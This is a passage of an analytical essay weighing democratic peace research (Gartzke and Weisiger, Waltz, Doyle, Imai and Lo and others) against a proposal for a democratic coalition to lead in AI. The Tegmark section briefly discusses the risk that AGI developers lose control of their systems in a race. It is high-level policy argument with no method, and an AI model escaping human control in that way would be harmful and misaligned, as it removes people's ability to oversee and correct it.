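The rates could also change in a way that weakens the universal argument. The political scientists Erik Gartzke and Alex Weisiger suggest in *Permanent Friends?* (2012 draft, published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2013) that democracies cooperate partly because they face a common threat. When democracies are rare and surrounded by powerful autocracies, quarreling with each other is too dangerous. As they become common, the threat recedes and their other differences start to matter.

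They first built a computer simulation to show that this could work. Each of 50 actors had a label, "democracy" or "autocracy", and a position on a second issue such as economics. Actors preferred others to resemble them, but cared less about the label as it became more common. In each round the program picked one actor, which could conquer another and replace its regime. The program then shifted every actor's position slightly at random. The labels had no other meaning, so democracies in the simulation were no more peaceful by nature than autocracies.

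When democracies made up between 3 and 46 per cent of the actors, roughly their historical range, two democracies fought 0.57 per cent of the time, compared with 0.83 per cent for two autocracies and 3.7 per cent for mixed pairs. This apparent democratic peace, in which democracies fought each other less often than autocracies did, arose only because democracies were scarce. Over the full range from no democracies to all democracies, the figures for two democracies and two autocracies were almost identical, at 0.77 and 0.78 per cent.

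Gartzke and Weisiger then studied real disputes, using 634,684 yearly observations of pairs of states between 1816 and 2000. They controlled for distance, shared borders, alliances, relative power and whether either state was a major power. They report that the chance of a new militarized dispute between two full democracies in a given year "almost triples" as democracies go from 3 to 46 per cent of all states, reaching about 0.06 per cent. Over the same range, the chance for a full democracy and a full autocracy falls to about 0.07 per cent. If those figures are right, turning the remaining autocracies into democracies would do little for peace. They also extend their estimates to a mostly democratic world, where disputes between democracies keep becoming more likely, but they warn that this part is speculative.

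There are several reasons to doubt the increase. The published coefficients imply that the risk roughly doubles, not triples. More importantly, the equation measures how different two regimes are, so two democracies and two autocracies both score zero and get the same trend as democracy spreads. The theory, however, predicts that democracies should drift apart while the shrinking group of autocracies draws together. A rise in disputes between autocracies could therefore show up as a rise between democracies. The estimated rise for similar regimes also stops being statistically significant when the equation includes the calendar year, so it might reflect something else that changed over time. With a control for trade, which restricts the data to 1950 onwards, there is no longer significant evidence that the effect of regime difference depends on the number of democracies.

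Allan Dafoe, John Oneal and Bruce Russett defended the democratic peace against Gartzke and Weisiger in *The Democratic Peace* (2013). After correcting errors in the data and tests that did not directly address Gartzke and Weisiger's question, they found the opposite trend, with pairs of democracies becoming more peaceful after 1816 as the share of democracies grew. Oneal and Russett were defending a literature they had done much to create, but the problem with the original tests is a good reason to take their correction seriously.

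Ray also replied, in *War on Democratic Peace* (2013), that it was odd to control for how similar two regimes are, since two democracies are similar by definition and any such control will absorb some of the effect of democracy. He also argued that democracies could stay at peace even if their interests diverged, because they can make credible promises and they respect each other's ability to fight.

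In *Under Construction* (2014), Gartzke and Weisiger claimed that economic development and differences between regimes explain peace better than the spread of democracy does. *Built to last* (2016) reported errors and unstable results in their tests. After correcting these problems, it found that a materially strong community of democracies makes militarized violence less likely.

The evidence so far favours the critics of Gartzke and Weisiger, so there is no strong reason to think the bond between democracies has been weakening. But the universal argument depends on that bond holding when nearly every state is a democracy and no autocracy is left to unite against, and nobody has data on such a world.

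### A coalition that admits non-democracies

Amodei's coalition might not produce that world anyway, because its requirements for members do not include free elections. Members would have to share chips, defend each other, reject AI-powered repression, coordinate their testing of dangerous AI models, and adopt safeguards similar to those Amodei proposes for the United States. Those safeguards include a ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home, some form of oversight that could stop such weapons from carrying out unlawful orders, and a right to AI advice for people whom the government takes action against. Amodei writes that it is important for the most powerful nations to be democracies, "or at least" for there to be strong protections against AI-driven repression.

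Singapore shows how a country could meet the standards without being a democracy as most researchers define it. It has capable courts and regulators and could probably adopt most of these rules if it wanted to. But the same party has governed it since 1959, and its Polity score is well below the usual threshold for a democracy.

Even a few non-democratic members would leave many pairs of countries in the coalition outside the finding. A coalition of 40 democracies and 10 non-democracies would have 1,225 pairs of members, of which 780 would be pairs of democracies, 400 would be mixed and 45 would be pairs of non-democracies. The democratic peace would not cover 36 per cent of the pairs. If every country joined and half were democracies, it would cover only about a quarter.

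Members might still keep the peace for other reasons. They would depend on each other for chips, share a common defence and stand to lose a great deal if expelled. A country thinking of attacking another member would have to consider how the United States, probably by far the strongest member, would respond. Any peace that rested on the threat of that response would come from American dominance. Oneal and Russett found that having one very strong power in the system had varied effects, whereas widespread democracy consistently promoted peace.

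NATO is a useful precedent because the United States has led it from the start and not all of its members have been democracies. In 1964, Turkey was preparing to invade Cyprus but held back after President Lyndon Johnson warned against it in a blunt letter. In 1974, Greece's military government backed a coup in Cyprus, and Turkey invaded despite American pressure. Greece and Turkey came close to war although both were in the alliance. Shared democracy could not have helped because Greece was not a democracy at the time.

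The leader might also use its control over AI without consulting the other members. According to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models on 12 June, the day after Amodei published his proposal. A coalition in which one government can do this differs from Kant's league, which was to have no power over its members. Such a coalition would also be vulnerable if the leader fell behind in AI, because peace based on dominance might not survive the loss of that lead, whereas peace based on shared democracy should.

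Amodei could reply that the standards would make members more democratic over time. Courts that can stop a ruler's drones limit the ruler, and a population free from AI surveillance would find it easier to demand elections. But he could bring the coalition closer to the democratic peace more directly by requiring countries to hold free elections before they join, as the European Union does. The coalition would then grow more slowly, because some of the countries it might most want to keep away from China would not qualify.

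## The case that the finding does not support AI dominance

The democratic peace covers only relations between democracies, so it would not cover relations between Amodei's coalition and China or Russia, even if the coalition admitted only countries with free elections. Opponents of AI dominance point to this limit, but they disagree widely with each other. Realists doubt that democracy has much to do with peace. Doyle thinks the peace is real but holds only between democracies. Several writers on AI think the race itself is the main danger, and others want rules that China helps to write.

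Realists and Doyle discuss the democratic peace directly, but the AI critics Max Tegmark, Robert Wright and Jordan Ryan never mention it. They are relevant here only because they dispute other premises that a supporter of democratic AI dominance needs, especially that a clear lead would deter war and that democracies would not abuse that lead.

### Peace as a result of power

Realists explain war and peace mainly by how power is distributed among states. Waltz argues in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) that because no authority stands above states to protect them from each other, a government can never be sure that today's friend won't be tomorrow's enemy, whatever the friend's constitution. Democracy may remove some causes of war, but it can't remove this uncertainty.

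Waltz therefore looks for other reasons why democracies have stayed at peace with each other. One is a shared enemy. Britain and France came close to war in 1898 over Fashoda, in what is now South Sudan, and Waltz, drawing on Christopher Layne's case studies, thinks they held back because they feared Germany. Another is strength, since powerful states can often get their way without a war, and some of the main democracies have been among the most powerful states of their time. As an example, he writes that American troops toppled Juan Bosch, the elected president of the Dominican Republic, but Dominican officers had removed Bosch in 1963. The Americans landed in 1965, after his supporters rebelled to bring him back.

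His case against dominance follows from the same starting point:

1. A state with far more power than it needs is tempted to use it.
2. Weaker states fear this even if the strong state behaves well, because they don't know how it will behave later.
3. They arm themselves or form alliances against it, as other states did against Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler.

Democracy doesn't break this sequence, and Waltz thinks it can make the first step worse. Citizens of a dominant democracy tend to believe that their country is good because it is democratic, and their leaders may decide that the way to keep the peace is to defeat autocracies and make them democratic. "Unbalanced power, whoever wields it, is a potential danger to others," he writes. He was describing the 1990s, the period that Amodei hopes AI could make permanent, and he thought a world with one dominant power was the least durable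 arrangement.

Waltz concedes that democracies rarely fight each other and that they probably have fewer faults than other governments. He also admits that he expected NATO to fade away once the Soviet Union was gone, but it gained members. He attributes his error to underestimating "America's folly".

Supporters of a democratic lead can challenge Waltz's prediction that states will balance against a dominant power. After 1991 the European democracies and Japan lived alongside an overwhelmingly strong United States, with no Soviet threat to hold them together, and none of them armed against it. The democratic peace explains this more easily than realism does. Waltz replies that other states will eventually balance American power but that his theory can't predict when, which makes the prediction very hard to refute.

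Realism also gives Americans no reason to give up a lead in AI. If strength keeps a country safe, a realist in Washington should want better AI than China has. John Mearsheimer, for example, spends a chapter of *The Great Delusion* trying to disprove liberal theories of peace, according to The National Interest's *John Mearsheimer and the Future of the Damaged Liberal Dream*. Yet he has long wanted the United States to stop China from dominating Asia. Realists do reject the claim that an American lead would be good for everyone else's security too.

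### A peace that covers only democracies

In *Liberal internationalism*, Doyle thinks the realists are wrong about how democracies treat each other but largely right about how they treat everyone else. He traces both patterns to the belief, held by citizens of liberal states, that a government is just if it rests on the consent of its people. They therefore assume that other liberal states are just and deserve accommodation, which he calls a "presumption of amity". Governments that rule without consent seem to be committing aggression against their own people already, so liberals also suspect their foreign policy, which he calls a "presumption of enmity".

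Suspicion then leads governments to restrict contact with the other side, so fewer people have a reason to ease tensions, and a single dispute can come to define the whole relationship. Doyle says both presumptions may be accurate and may also be self-fulfilling.

Much of Amodei's evidence that the Chinese Communist Party would be dangerous with powerful AI is about how it treats Chinese citizens. He may be right, but Doyle thinks this kind of reasoning has led liberal states into unnecessary conflicts.

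Doyle doesn't blame democracies for all of these conflicts. He thinks many of their wars were defensive, because autocracies show them no special restraint, and he still defends the original finding in *Why They Don't Fight* (2024). His work also contains the best argument for supporters of a coalition to use. He credits the separate peace with making possible the alliances that gave the West far greater resources than the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. Supporters can therefore use the dyadic version to explain why a coalition of democracies would hold together. That is a reason to expect the coalition to be strong, but it doesn't show how the coalition would use its strength.

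The policy Doyle draws from his work is quite different from Amodei's. In *Cold Peace* (2023), he argues that autocrats in China and Russia mainly fear their own citizens, not foreign armies. If so, a promise not to invade would do little to reassure them while democracies were still trying to change their system of government. He wants a détente that rules out "subversive transformation". Democracies could still criticise and persuade, but both sides would ban armed proxy interventions, covert operations against each other's political institutions, and cyberattacks on those institutions and vital infrastructure.

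Amodei wants democratic intelligence services to use AI to do much of what Doyle would ban. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that he completely rejects AI-powered mass surveillance and propaganda against a democracy's own population but considers the same tools legitimate against autocratic adversaries. He also hopes to give everyone a device that dictators can't block. This falls somewhere between persuasion and subversion, and the Chinese government would call it subversion.

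Supporters of a democratic lead in AI could reply that détente needs two willing sides and that Russia invaded Ukraine anyway. Doyle doesn't ask democracies to disarm, and he supports sending weapons to Ukraine and welcomed Finland and Sweden into NATO. A supporter could accept his whole programme and still want the lead, as Aschenbrenner nearly did when he proposed offering China a guarantee of non-interference once America was clearly ahead. But that supporter would have to give up on using AI to spread democracy, which is the main thing the argument uses the dyadic version of the theory to justify.

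### Critics of the race itself

Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, argues in *The Hopium Wars*, his 2024 essay on the entente strategy, that an AI race between the West and China would have no winner, so his argument doesn't depend on which side would make the better one. He expects that if the West races, China almost certainly will too, and both sides will cut corners on safety. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as humans. He thinks researchers are closer to building it than to knowing how to control it, so whoever builds it first will lose control of it and everyone will suffer. He calls this a "suicide race" rather than an arms race, because the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser.

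His alternative is to go "full steam ahead" with what he calls tool AI, systems that people can control and use for specific goals, and to hold back AGI until its developers can show that it is safe. He compares this to drug approval. Developers would have to quantify the risk, as jet engine makers do when they show a failure rate below 0.0001 per cent per hour. He thinks the United States and China would each adopt such standards out of self-interest and then jointly press other countries to follow. A democracy and an autocracy would then run the world's AI policy together, instead of democracies taking the lead.

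Tegmark acknowledges that Amodei and Aschenbrenner take the danger of losing control seriously but expect to avoid it. A commenter on his essay identified the underlying disagreement as whether losing control of AI is more dangerous than permanent authoritarianism. As an invented example, if racing raised the chance of losing control by 10 percentage points and lowered the chance of permanent authoritarianism by 30, it would be worthwhile only if losing control were less than three times as bad as permanent authoritarianism. The commenter suspects that Amodei puts the chance of permanent authoritarianism at 50 to 75 per cent if nobody acts to prevent it, and the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 25 per cent.

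The weakest step in Tegmark's argument is the claim that a Western race causes a Chinese one. China has its own reasons to want powerful AI and might race anyway. Supporters can also say that a lead gives democracies room to slow down, as Amodei proposed in September. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group at Georgia Tech, had already raised a difficulty with this. After 1,324 employees of AI companies called in July for an international effort to pace AI development, the group pointed out that this would require cooperation with China, the country that Anthropic wants to deny advanced chips, and called the combination incoherent. That seems too strong, since the United States signed SALT with Moscow while it and its allies were restricting technology exports to the Soviet bloc. But China would probably ask for some relief from the chip controls in return for slowing down.

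Writing in his newsletter Nonzero in February 2026, Wright asks whether American dominance would be good if America won the AI race safely. He grants that a Chinese victory would be worrying. But by his count, the United States has violated the UN Charter's ban on aggression in Grenada, Panama, Serbia and Iraq, and more recently in Iran and Venezuela, while China has not attacked a sovereign state since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. He concludes that either country's dominance would be dangerous in its own way. He favours talks with China, with some form of international governance as the long-term goal, partly because a side losing the race might take extreme measures to avoid subjugation.

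Nearly all the governments on Wright's list were autocracies, so the list doesn't contradict the dyadic version of the democratic peace. But it weakens the premise that democracies with a clear lead won't start wars, because China would be in the same position as those countries.

Supporters have a fairly good answer. China was much weaker than the United States for most of that period, so its restraint is little evidence of what it would do with overwhelming power. The Soviet Union, an autocracy closer to America in power, invaded Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan. Wright's standard also leaves out smaller uses of force, such as the 1988 Spratly Islands clash in which Chinese forces killed 64 Vietnamese. Even so, this answer shows only that an autocracy might be worse, and a country outside both blocs might reasonably fear dominance by either.

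*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay in the magazine *Current Affairs*, goes further than Wright and describes China as the more rational and trustworthy of the two. The reply about weakness applies more strongly here. The essay's better point is about the security dilemma, in which one country arms to defend itself, another feels threatened and arms in response, and both end up less safe. It also compares Amodei's entente to the alliances of 1914, which turned a local crisis into a world war. But NATO and the Warsaw Pact were also heavily armed blocs, and they never fought each other directly. Waltz thought the two superpowers had usefully constrained each other, so a realist might prefer two evenly matched AI blocs to one dominant bloc.

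Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepts that the competition is real but questions whether the first to reach AGI would gain a permanent advantage. If the advantage is temporary, the coalition would have provoked its rivals for a few years of superiority. Even great superiority has limits. In 1998, when the United States had no serious rival, it couldn't stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons.

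### Rules that rivals help to write

Ryan (2026) is the most sympathetic to Amodei. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, which the Toda Peace Institute published three days after Amodei's June proposal, he welcomes the plan for governments to test powerful models and block dangerous ones, but objects to the coalition of democracies.

Ryan argues that the risks Amodei describes don't stop at the coalition's borders. A pathogen designed with the help of an AI model would kill people in member and non-member countries alike. Managing such risks requires verification, meaning the ability to see what is happening wherever the danger is, including in China. It also requires legitimacy, meaning that the countries expected to follow the rules had some part in writing them. A closed group of democracies would struggle to achieve either. Poorer countries have the most to lose, he thinks,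 because their hospitals and computer networks are least able to cope, yet Amodei's proposal treats them only as recipients of benefits.

Ryan's is a different kind of objection from Wright's or Waltz's. It would stand even if the coalition were entirely peaceful, because an accident or a terrorist attack isn't a war between states.

Ryan takes the nuclear age as his model. It produced alliances, but also the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Amodei's analogy to Atoms for Peace supports Ryan's case, because that program led to the creation of the agency, and the Soviet Union was a founding member. Aschenbrenner, however, argues that American military power ultimately upheld the non-proliferation system.

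The United States and the Soviet Union drafted most of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty between them, then asked other countries to sign. India refused, partly because the treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. The treaty is a good precedent for rivals making rules together, but a poor one for Ryan's hope that the most exposed countries would be central to the process. It looks more like Tegmark's plan for two great powers to put pressure on the rest.

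Ryan himself raises the best objection to his proposal, which is that governments spent a decade negotiating inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention. The talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. He takes this as a reason to start designing verification early. A supporter of a democratic lead could reply that the coalition can start now and rivals can join when inspection becomes possible, and Ryan agrees that coordination among democracies is a beginning. Some supporters oppose even that. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) start from AI's potential to amplify a state's power. Waltz would expect states that think this way to obey an AI agency only while it suited them.

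### Where the views part

Most of these disputes come down to six questions.

- **Is the finding sound?** Supporters who hope that spreading democracy will end war must believe that democracies keep the peace because they are democracies. Realists must believe that shared enemies and unequal power explain it. Doyle sides with the supporters here.
- **How do democracies treat autocracies?** Anyone who relies on democratic restraint must believe that a far stronger United States would not attack China. Wright must believe that America's record is a fair guide to what it would do with a lead in AI.
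- **What causes the peace?** If the cause is voters' fear of casualties, supporters must believe that it will survive once machines do most of the fighting. If it is mutual recognition between liberal states, as Doyle thinks, they need something else to explain why China would be safe.
- **Does coercion short of war count?** Amodei must believe that democracies can sabotage autocracies from within without bringing war closer. Doyle must believe that they can't, or that the risk is too great.
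- **What happens during the transition?** Supporters of spreading democracy must believe that countries can become democracies without causing more wars on the way. Their opponents need only believe that the way there is dangerous enough to outweigh a peace that might be decades off.
- **Can the leader's promises be trusted?** Aschenbrenner must believe that China would accept a guarantee from a country that was about to become much stronger. Waltz thinks that no such guarantee can be relied on. Tegmark and Ryan must believe that inspection could make up for the lack of trust, and that China would allow it.

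## Is peace between democracies real, and does democracy cause it?

Hardly anyone disputes that wars between democracies are rare. Critics argue either that this is due to chance, or that something else, such as a shared enemy or a settled border, keeps these countries at peace and would do so whatever their form of government.

### Luck

In *The Insignificance of the Liberal Peace* (1994), David Spiro argues that the absence of wars between democracies may be roughly what chance would produce. War is unlikely for any two states in any given year, and for most of the past two centuries there were few democracies.

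Suppose a world has 50 states, which form 1,225 pairs. If 12 of the states are democracies, they form 66 pairs, or 5.4 per cent of the total. If three pairs go to war in one year and chance alone picks them, the expected number of democratic pairs among them is 3 × 0.054, or about 0.16, and the probability that there are none is 0.946³, or about 85 per cent. One year without a war between democracies is therefore almost no evidence of a democratic peace. Spiro applied this method to the historical record year by year and found that the absence of such wars was rarely statistically significant outside the First World War.

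Russett replied, in *And Yet It Moves* (1995), that anyone who divides the evidence into pieces this small will find nothing statistically significant. If 300 pairs were picked at random over 100 years like the one above, about 16 would be democratic, and the probability of picking no democratic pairs would be less than one in ten million.

But adding up the years treats wars as independent events, which they are not. In Babst's First World War data, where 14 per cent of all pairs were at war, the probability of finding no war among the 45 pairs of elected governments is about 0.1 per cent if the pairs are independent. If Britain and its four dominions are counted as one actor, only 15 pairs remain and the probability rises to about 11 per cent.

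Most studies find that democracies also have fewer militarized disputes with each other. Because disputes are much more common than wars, luck seems unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The possibility of luck is still a good reason not to read much into the nineteenth-century record.

### Shared enemies

In *Polities and Peace* (1995), Henry Farber and Joanne Gowa compare conflict before and after the world wars. They found that before 1914 democracies were about as likely to fight each other as other pairs of states were, and that democracies had significantly fewer disputes with each other only after 1945. They attribute this difference to the Cold War, which gave most democracies the same enemy and brought many of them into the same alliances.

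Oneal and Russett responded to this in *The Kantian Peace*, which controlled for alliances and found that the benefits of democracy were not limited to the Cold War. Spiro's problem also applies to Farber and Gowa's result for the years before 1914, because there were too few democracies then to detect a real difference reliably.

Controlling for alliances also hides part of democracy's effect if democracies ally with each other because they trust each other. And a shared enemy did not reliably keep other states at peace. El Salvador and Honduras, both anti-communist and in the American alliance system, fought a war in 1969 that killed a few thousand people.

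### Four crises that stopped short of war

In *Kant or Cant* (1994), Christopher Layne examined crises in which democracies nearly fought and asked why they did not go to war. He reasoned that if democracies keep the peace because they respect each other, their leaders would avoid threats and their citizens would oppose war.

| Crisis | What happened | Why it ended without war, according to Layne |
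|---|---|---|
| *Trent* affair, 1861 | An American warship seized two Confederate envoys from a British ship. Britain demanded their release and sent troops to Canada. | The Union could not fight Britain and the Confederacy at once. |
| Venezuela, 1895–96 | The United States demanded that Britain accept arbitration over Venezuela's border with British Guiana. | Britain had too many rivals elsewhere. |
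| Fashoda, 1898 | British and French expeditions claimed the same place on the upper Nile. | France was weaker at sea and feared Germany. |
| The Ruhr, 1923 | French and Belgian troops occupied Germany's industrial heartland to extract reparations. | Germany was too weak to resist by force. |

Layne read government records and the statements of leading politicians. According to the Democracy Action Lab, he found very little evidence that public opinion or parliamentary debate reflected a norm against war between democracies.

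Layne's cases are good evidence that leaders in a crisis think mostly about power. They are weaker evidence that democracy made no difference, because all four crises ended without war and he did not compare them with a matching set of crises between democracies and autocracies. If half of such mixed crises ended in war and democracy made no difference, there would be a one in sixteen chance of all four of Layne's crises ending peacefully. That hints at an effect, but four cases are too few to establish one. Owen, who also studied the two Anglo-American crises, concluded that liberal opinion did help to restrain the governments.

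### Capitalism

Erik Gartzke argues in *The Capitalist Peace* (2007) that the peace exists among rich, financially open countries, most of which happen to be democracies. Wealth in such countries lies in skills and capital, which an invader cannot easily seize. Open financial markets also let governments show resolve without fighting, since a leader who lets investors flee over a dispute is visibly accepting economic damage. When Gartzke added measures of development, financial openness and shared interests to a standard analysis of disputes, whether both countries were democracies no longer had a statistically significant effect.

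Allan Dafoe re-examined Gartzke's result in *Statistical Critiques of the Democratic Peace* (2011) and traced it to three choices. Gartzke left out observations of certain communist countries and observations from before 1966, included controls for region, and specified the controls for time wrongly. When Dafoe addressed these problems, the effect of democracy came back.

The missing observations are a particular problem for a theory about capitalism, because communist countries differ most from capitalist ones. But Dafoe's reply doesn't show that markets have no effect. The Democracy Action Lab also cites work by Katja Kleinberg and colleagues, who found in 2012 that pairs of states have less incentive to fight when they trade with many other partners. Trade and democracy could both reduce conflict.

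### Settled borders

In *Bordering on Peace* (2007), Douglas Gibler argues that settled borders lead to both peace and democracy. In his account, states with unsettled borders keep large armies and concentrate power in a few hands, which is bad for democracy. Neighbours that settle their borders have less to fight about, and their governments are freer to share power. Among neighbouring states, he found that joint democracy had little effect on conflict once he controlled for the features that make a border stable.

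*The Cart and the Horse Redux*, by Andrew Owsiak and John Vasquez, has since supported this argument, finding that most neighbours settled their borders before both became democracies.

India and Pakistan seem to fit. Both had elected governments when they fought over Kargil in 1999, and they had no agreed border in that part of Kashmir. At least about a thousand soldiers died. Defenders of the democratic peace can reply that Pakistan's army planned the operation, that it is disputed how much the prime minister knew, and that the army overthrew him that October. Because of the coup, a data set that scores each regime at the end of the year records Pakistan as an autocracy for 1999.

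Gibler's argument probably explains part of the peace between neighbours. It is less useful for explaining peace between countries such as Britain and the United States, which have often had interests in the same places but are not neighbours. Democracy could still have some effect if he is right, since a settled border can become unsettled again and democracies may be less inclined to reopen the dispute.

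### American power

Patrick McDonald argues in *Great Powers, Hierarchy, and Endogenous Regimes* (2015) that great powers shape both the regimes of weaker states and the peace among them. The winners of the world wars and the Cold War shaped the international order that followed. They favoured governments like their own in weaker states, protected those states and stopped them fighting one another. The United States did this for democracies and the Soviet Union for communist countries. McDonald reports that the effect of joint democracy on peace disappears once he accounts for these relationships with great powers.

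His theory explains why democracies tend to appear in waves after great powers win, which the usual theory doesn't. But it fits poorly with the record of democracies outside the American order. India and Switzerland have never been American allies, and neither has fought a clear war against another consolidated democracy since 1945.

McDonald's theory matters more to the argument about AI than most of the others. If he is right, a lasting American lead in AI could preserve the peace among democracies by preserving American dominance. But creating more democracies wouldn't help unless they also joined the American order.

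### When one war affects another

These studies mostly treat each pair of states as if it decided about war independently of the others. *Triangulating War* (Campbell, Cranmer and Desmarais 2018) argues that this creates the illusion of a democratic peace. The United States and Britain were both fighting Nazi Germany, so it would have made no sense for them to fight each other. If democracies often quarrel with autocracies and join forces when they do, they will rarely fight each other, even if they have no particular respect for one another.

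To test this, the researchers built a network of states for each year from 1816 to 2001, linking any two that were in a dispute, which gave them 687,227 yearly observations of pairs. Their model can account for groups of three states as well as pairs. It counts cases in which two states of the same type each have a dispute with the same state of the opposite type, and also mixed triangles, in which those two states are in a dispute with each other as well.

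The table gives the model's coefficient for joint democracy. A negative coefficient means that democratic pairs have fewer disputes than mixed pairs, other things being equal.

| What the model includes | All disputes | Fatal disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Usual controls, such as distance and power | −0.76 | −0.91 |
| The above, plus common enemies and a general measure of triangles | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| The usual controls, plus common enemies and mixed triangles | 3.44 | 3.83 |

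In the first row, −0.91 means that the odds of a fatal dispute are about 60 per cent lower for democratic pairs. The second row shows no significant effect in either column. The third row shows a large effect in the opposite direction. Taken at face value, 3.83 means that a pair of democracies with no common enemy has 46 times a comparable mixed pair's odds of a fatal dispute.

The second row is a more serious challenge than the third. Mixed triangles are exceptionally rare, so the model has little data behind the coefficient of −6.86 it assigns them. For two democracies with one common enemy, the two coefficients add up to about −3, which means much lower odds of a dispute. Large coefficients that nearly cancel out may mean that the model cannot reliably separate two closely related variables.

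Campbell and colleagues support the surprising result by counting 177 fatal disputes between democracies, but they cite no source for the number. They also mention a fatal dispute between the United States and Canada over the Northwest Passage in 1991. No well-known record lists a death in such a dispute, and the famous 1985 quarrel over the passage killed nobody.

They fitted the model to data up to 1990 and tested how well it predicted conflict over the next eleven years. The network model did better than the ordinary one in all eleven years on a common measure of accuracy, but in only six on a measure better suited to rare events.

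Finally, Campbell and colleagues ran a simpler analysis 19,856 times, leaving out a different pair of states each time, to see which pairs contributed most to the democratic peace. Only two of the top ten, the United States and Canada and Britain and France, were mainly pairs of democracies. The others included Iran and Iraq, and the United States and North Korea. They call this the "smoking gun", but it is weak evidence against the democratic peace. The claim that democratic pairs are unusually peaceful is a comparison, so the result has to depend on how often other pairs fight.

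Their theory also gives democracy a larger role than they admit. They expect mixed pairs to have more disputes because different regimes want different things. Those disputes give democracies common enemies, which keep them at peace with each other. On this account, the type of government does cause the peace, though indirectly. This implies that democracies might stop getting along if there were no autocracies left, as Gartzke and Weisiger also suggested.

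### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Researchers can control for alliances, trade and borders, but not for a cause nobody has thought of. They can use a sensitivity analysis to estimate how strong such a cause would have to be to explain away a result.

The method comes from the debate over smoking. In the 1950s, the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might cause both a taste for cigarettes and lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied in 1959 that smokers were about nine times as likely as non-smokers to get lung cancer. If smoking were harmless, the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and nobody knew of anything like that.

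Imai and Lo (2021), in *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, applied this reasoning to pairs of states. They concluded that to explain away the peace between democracies, a hidden cause would have to be 47 times more prevalent among democratic pairs than among others. By this measure, the link between democracy and peace is at least five times as robust as the one between smoking and lung cancer. Unlike most regression methods, theirs doesn't assume that the hidden cause affects conflict in a particular way.

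The arithmetic is easiest to follow for a hidden cause of conflict, which would have to be more common among other pairs than among democratic ones. Suppose that democracy has no effect and that states fight only if they have a disputed border. The amount of conflict in each group then depends only on the share of its pairs that have one. For other pairs to have 47 times as much conflict as democratic pairs, disputed borders must be 47 times as common among them, for example 47 per cent against 1 per cent. If states without a disputed border can also fight, but having one makes conflict 100 times as likely, the gap must be wider. With disputed borders in 1 per cent of democratic pairs, about 93 per cent of the other pairs would need to have one.

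The 47-fold difference is in the share of pairs that lack the hidden cause of peace. In the first example, 99 per cent of democratic pairs and 53 per cent of other pairs have a settled border, so 1 per cent and 47 per cent lack one. The cause can therefore be quite common among other pairs, which the phrase "47 times more prevalent" doesn't suggest. But at least 98 per cent of democratic pairs must have it, because at most one in 47 can lack it.

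American protection alone can't explain why democracies fight each other so much less often than other pairs of countries do, because many pairs of democracies include at least one country that the United States doesn't protect. Even if American protection covered half of all democratic pairs and prevented every conflict among them, it could explain at most a twofold difference. Wealth has a similar problem, since India and many other democracies have been poor.

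In an appendix, Imai and Lo also tested known rival explanations decade by decade. Only financial openness was strong enough to explain the result away, and only in the 1980s, when they used Gartzke's measure of democracy and counted all militarized disputes. With a different measure of democracy, they found no relationship between democracy and peace in the 1980s when they counted only fatal disputes. That is probably because a single decade contains so few fatal disputes, but it also means the result is not equally strong across decades and measures.

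There are several things that the method can't rule out:

- **Peace may cause democracy.** Gibler's argument runs partly in this direction. A strong correlation is no help in telling which came first.
- **The counts may be wrong.** Disputes between democracies are so rare that recoding a few could change the ratio a great deal. If it rested on two disputes, a third would cut it from 47 to about 31.
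- **Wars may affect one another.** The method asks what distinguishes democratic pairs from other pairs. It doesn't model how a war between two states changes the choices of a third, which is the point of *Triangulating War*.
- **A very strong hidden cause may exist.** The analysis gives the strength it would need, and judging whether anything that strong is plausible is up to the reader.

Even with these limits, Imai and Lo's result makes it hard to believe that any one of the familiar rival explanations accounts for all of the peace between democracies. It is more compatible with several of them explaining part of it.

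Another weakness is the use of cut-offs to divide countries into democracies and non-democracies, which Ratner, in *Checking In On Democratic Peace*, describes as a core problem of definition. David Altman and colleagues address this in *An Interactive Model of the Democratic Peace* (2021) by using a sliding scale of democracy. According to the Democracy Action Lab, they found that having similar regimes is not enough for peace, but that higher levels of democracy make disputes less likely. This counts against any theory that two similar autocracies should be as safe with each other as two democracies.

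The Democracy Action Lab's November 2025 review concludes that the most sophisticated statistics support democracy as a primary cause of the peace, but that how democracy produces it remains unsettled. That seems fair, although "a primary cause" is a stronger claim than Imai and Lo's method can establish.

### Greenland

The United States' threats to take Greenland are the most serious recent test of peace between democracies. Greenland governs itself but belongs to Denmark, which is a democracy and a member of NATO. In January 2025, Trump said the United States needed to control the island. He refused to rule out using military or economic measures to get it, according to *Trump secures Greenland military deal* (Percival, 2026). A Danish poll in January 2025 found that 85 per cent of Greenlanders opposed joining the United States, according to Daily Sabah's *US, Denmark reach 'infinite'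 Greenland security deal*.

The dispute was at its worst in early 2026. Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Trump's Deal With Denmark*, reports that Trump threatened to impose tariffs on European allies until Greenland came under American control and suggested he might leave NATO. He also said, "one way or the other, we're going to have Greenland". The Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, warned that an American takeover would end the alliance, and European countries stepped up military exercises on the island (ABC News, *Trump signs US-Denmark-Greenland agreement to bolster Arctic security after prolonged tensions*, 2026).

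Trump then turned to negotiation. On 22 January, after he met the head of NATO, a source told AFP that the United States and Denmark would renegotiate their 1951 defence pact. The United States, Denmark and Greenland signed a deal in New York on 22 September. Denmark keeps sovereignty over Greenland, but the deal lets the United States build bases at Narsarsuaq and Mestersvig and expand the one it already has. It also gives the United States a say over sensitive foreign investment. The deal has no expiry date and would still apply if Greenland became independent.

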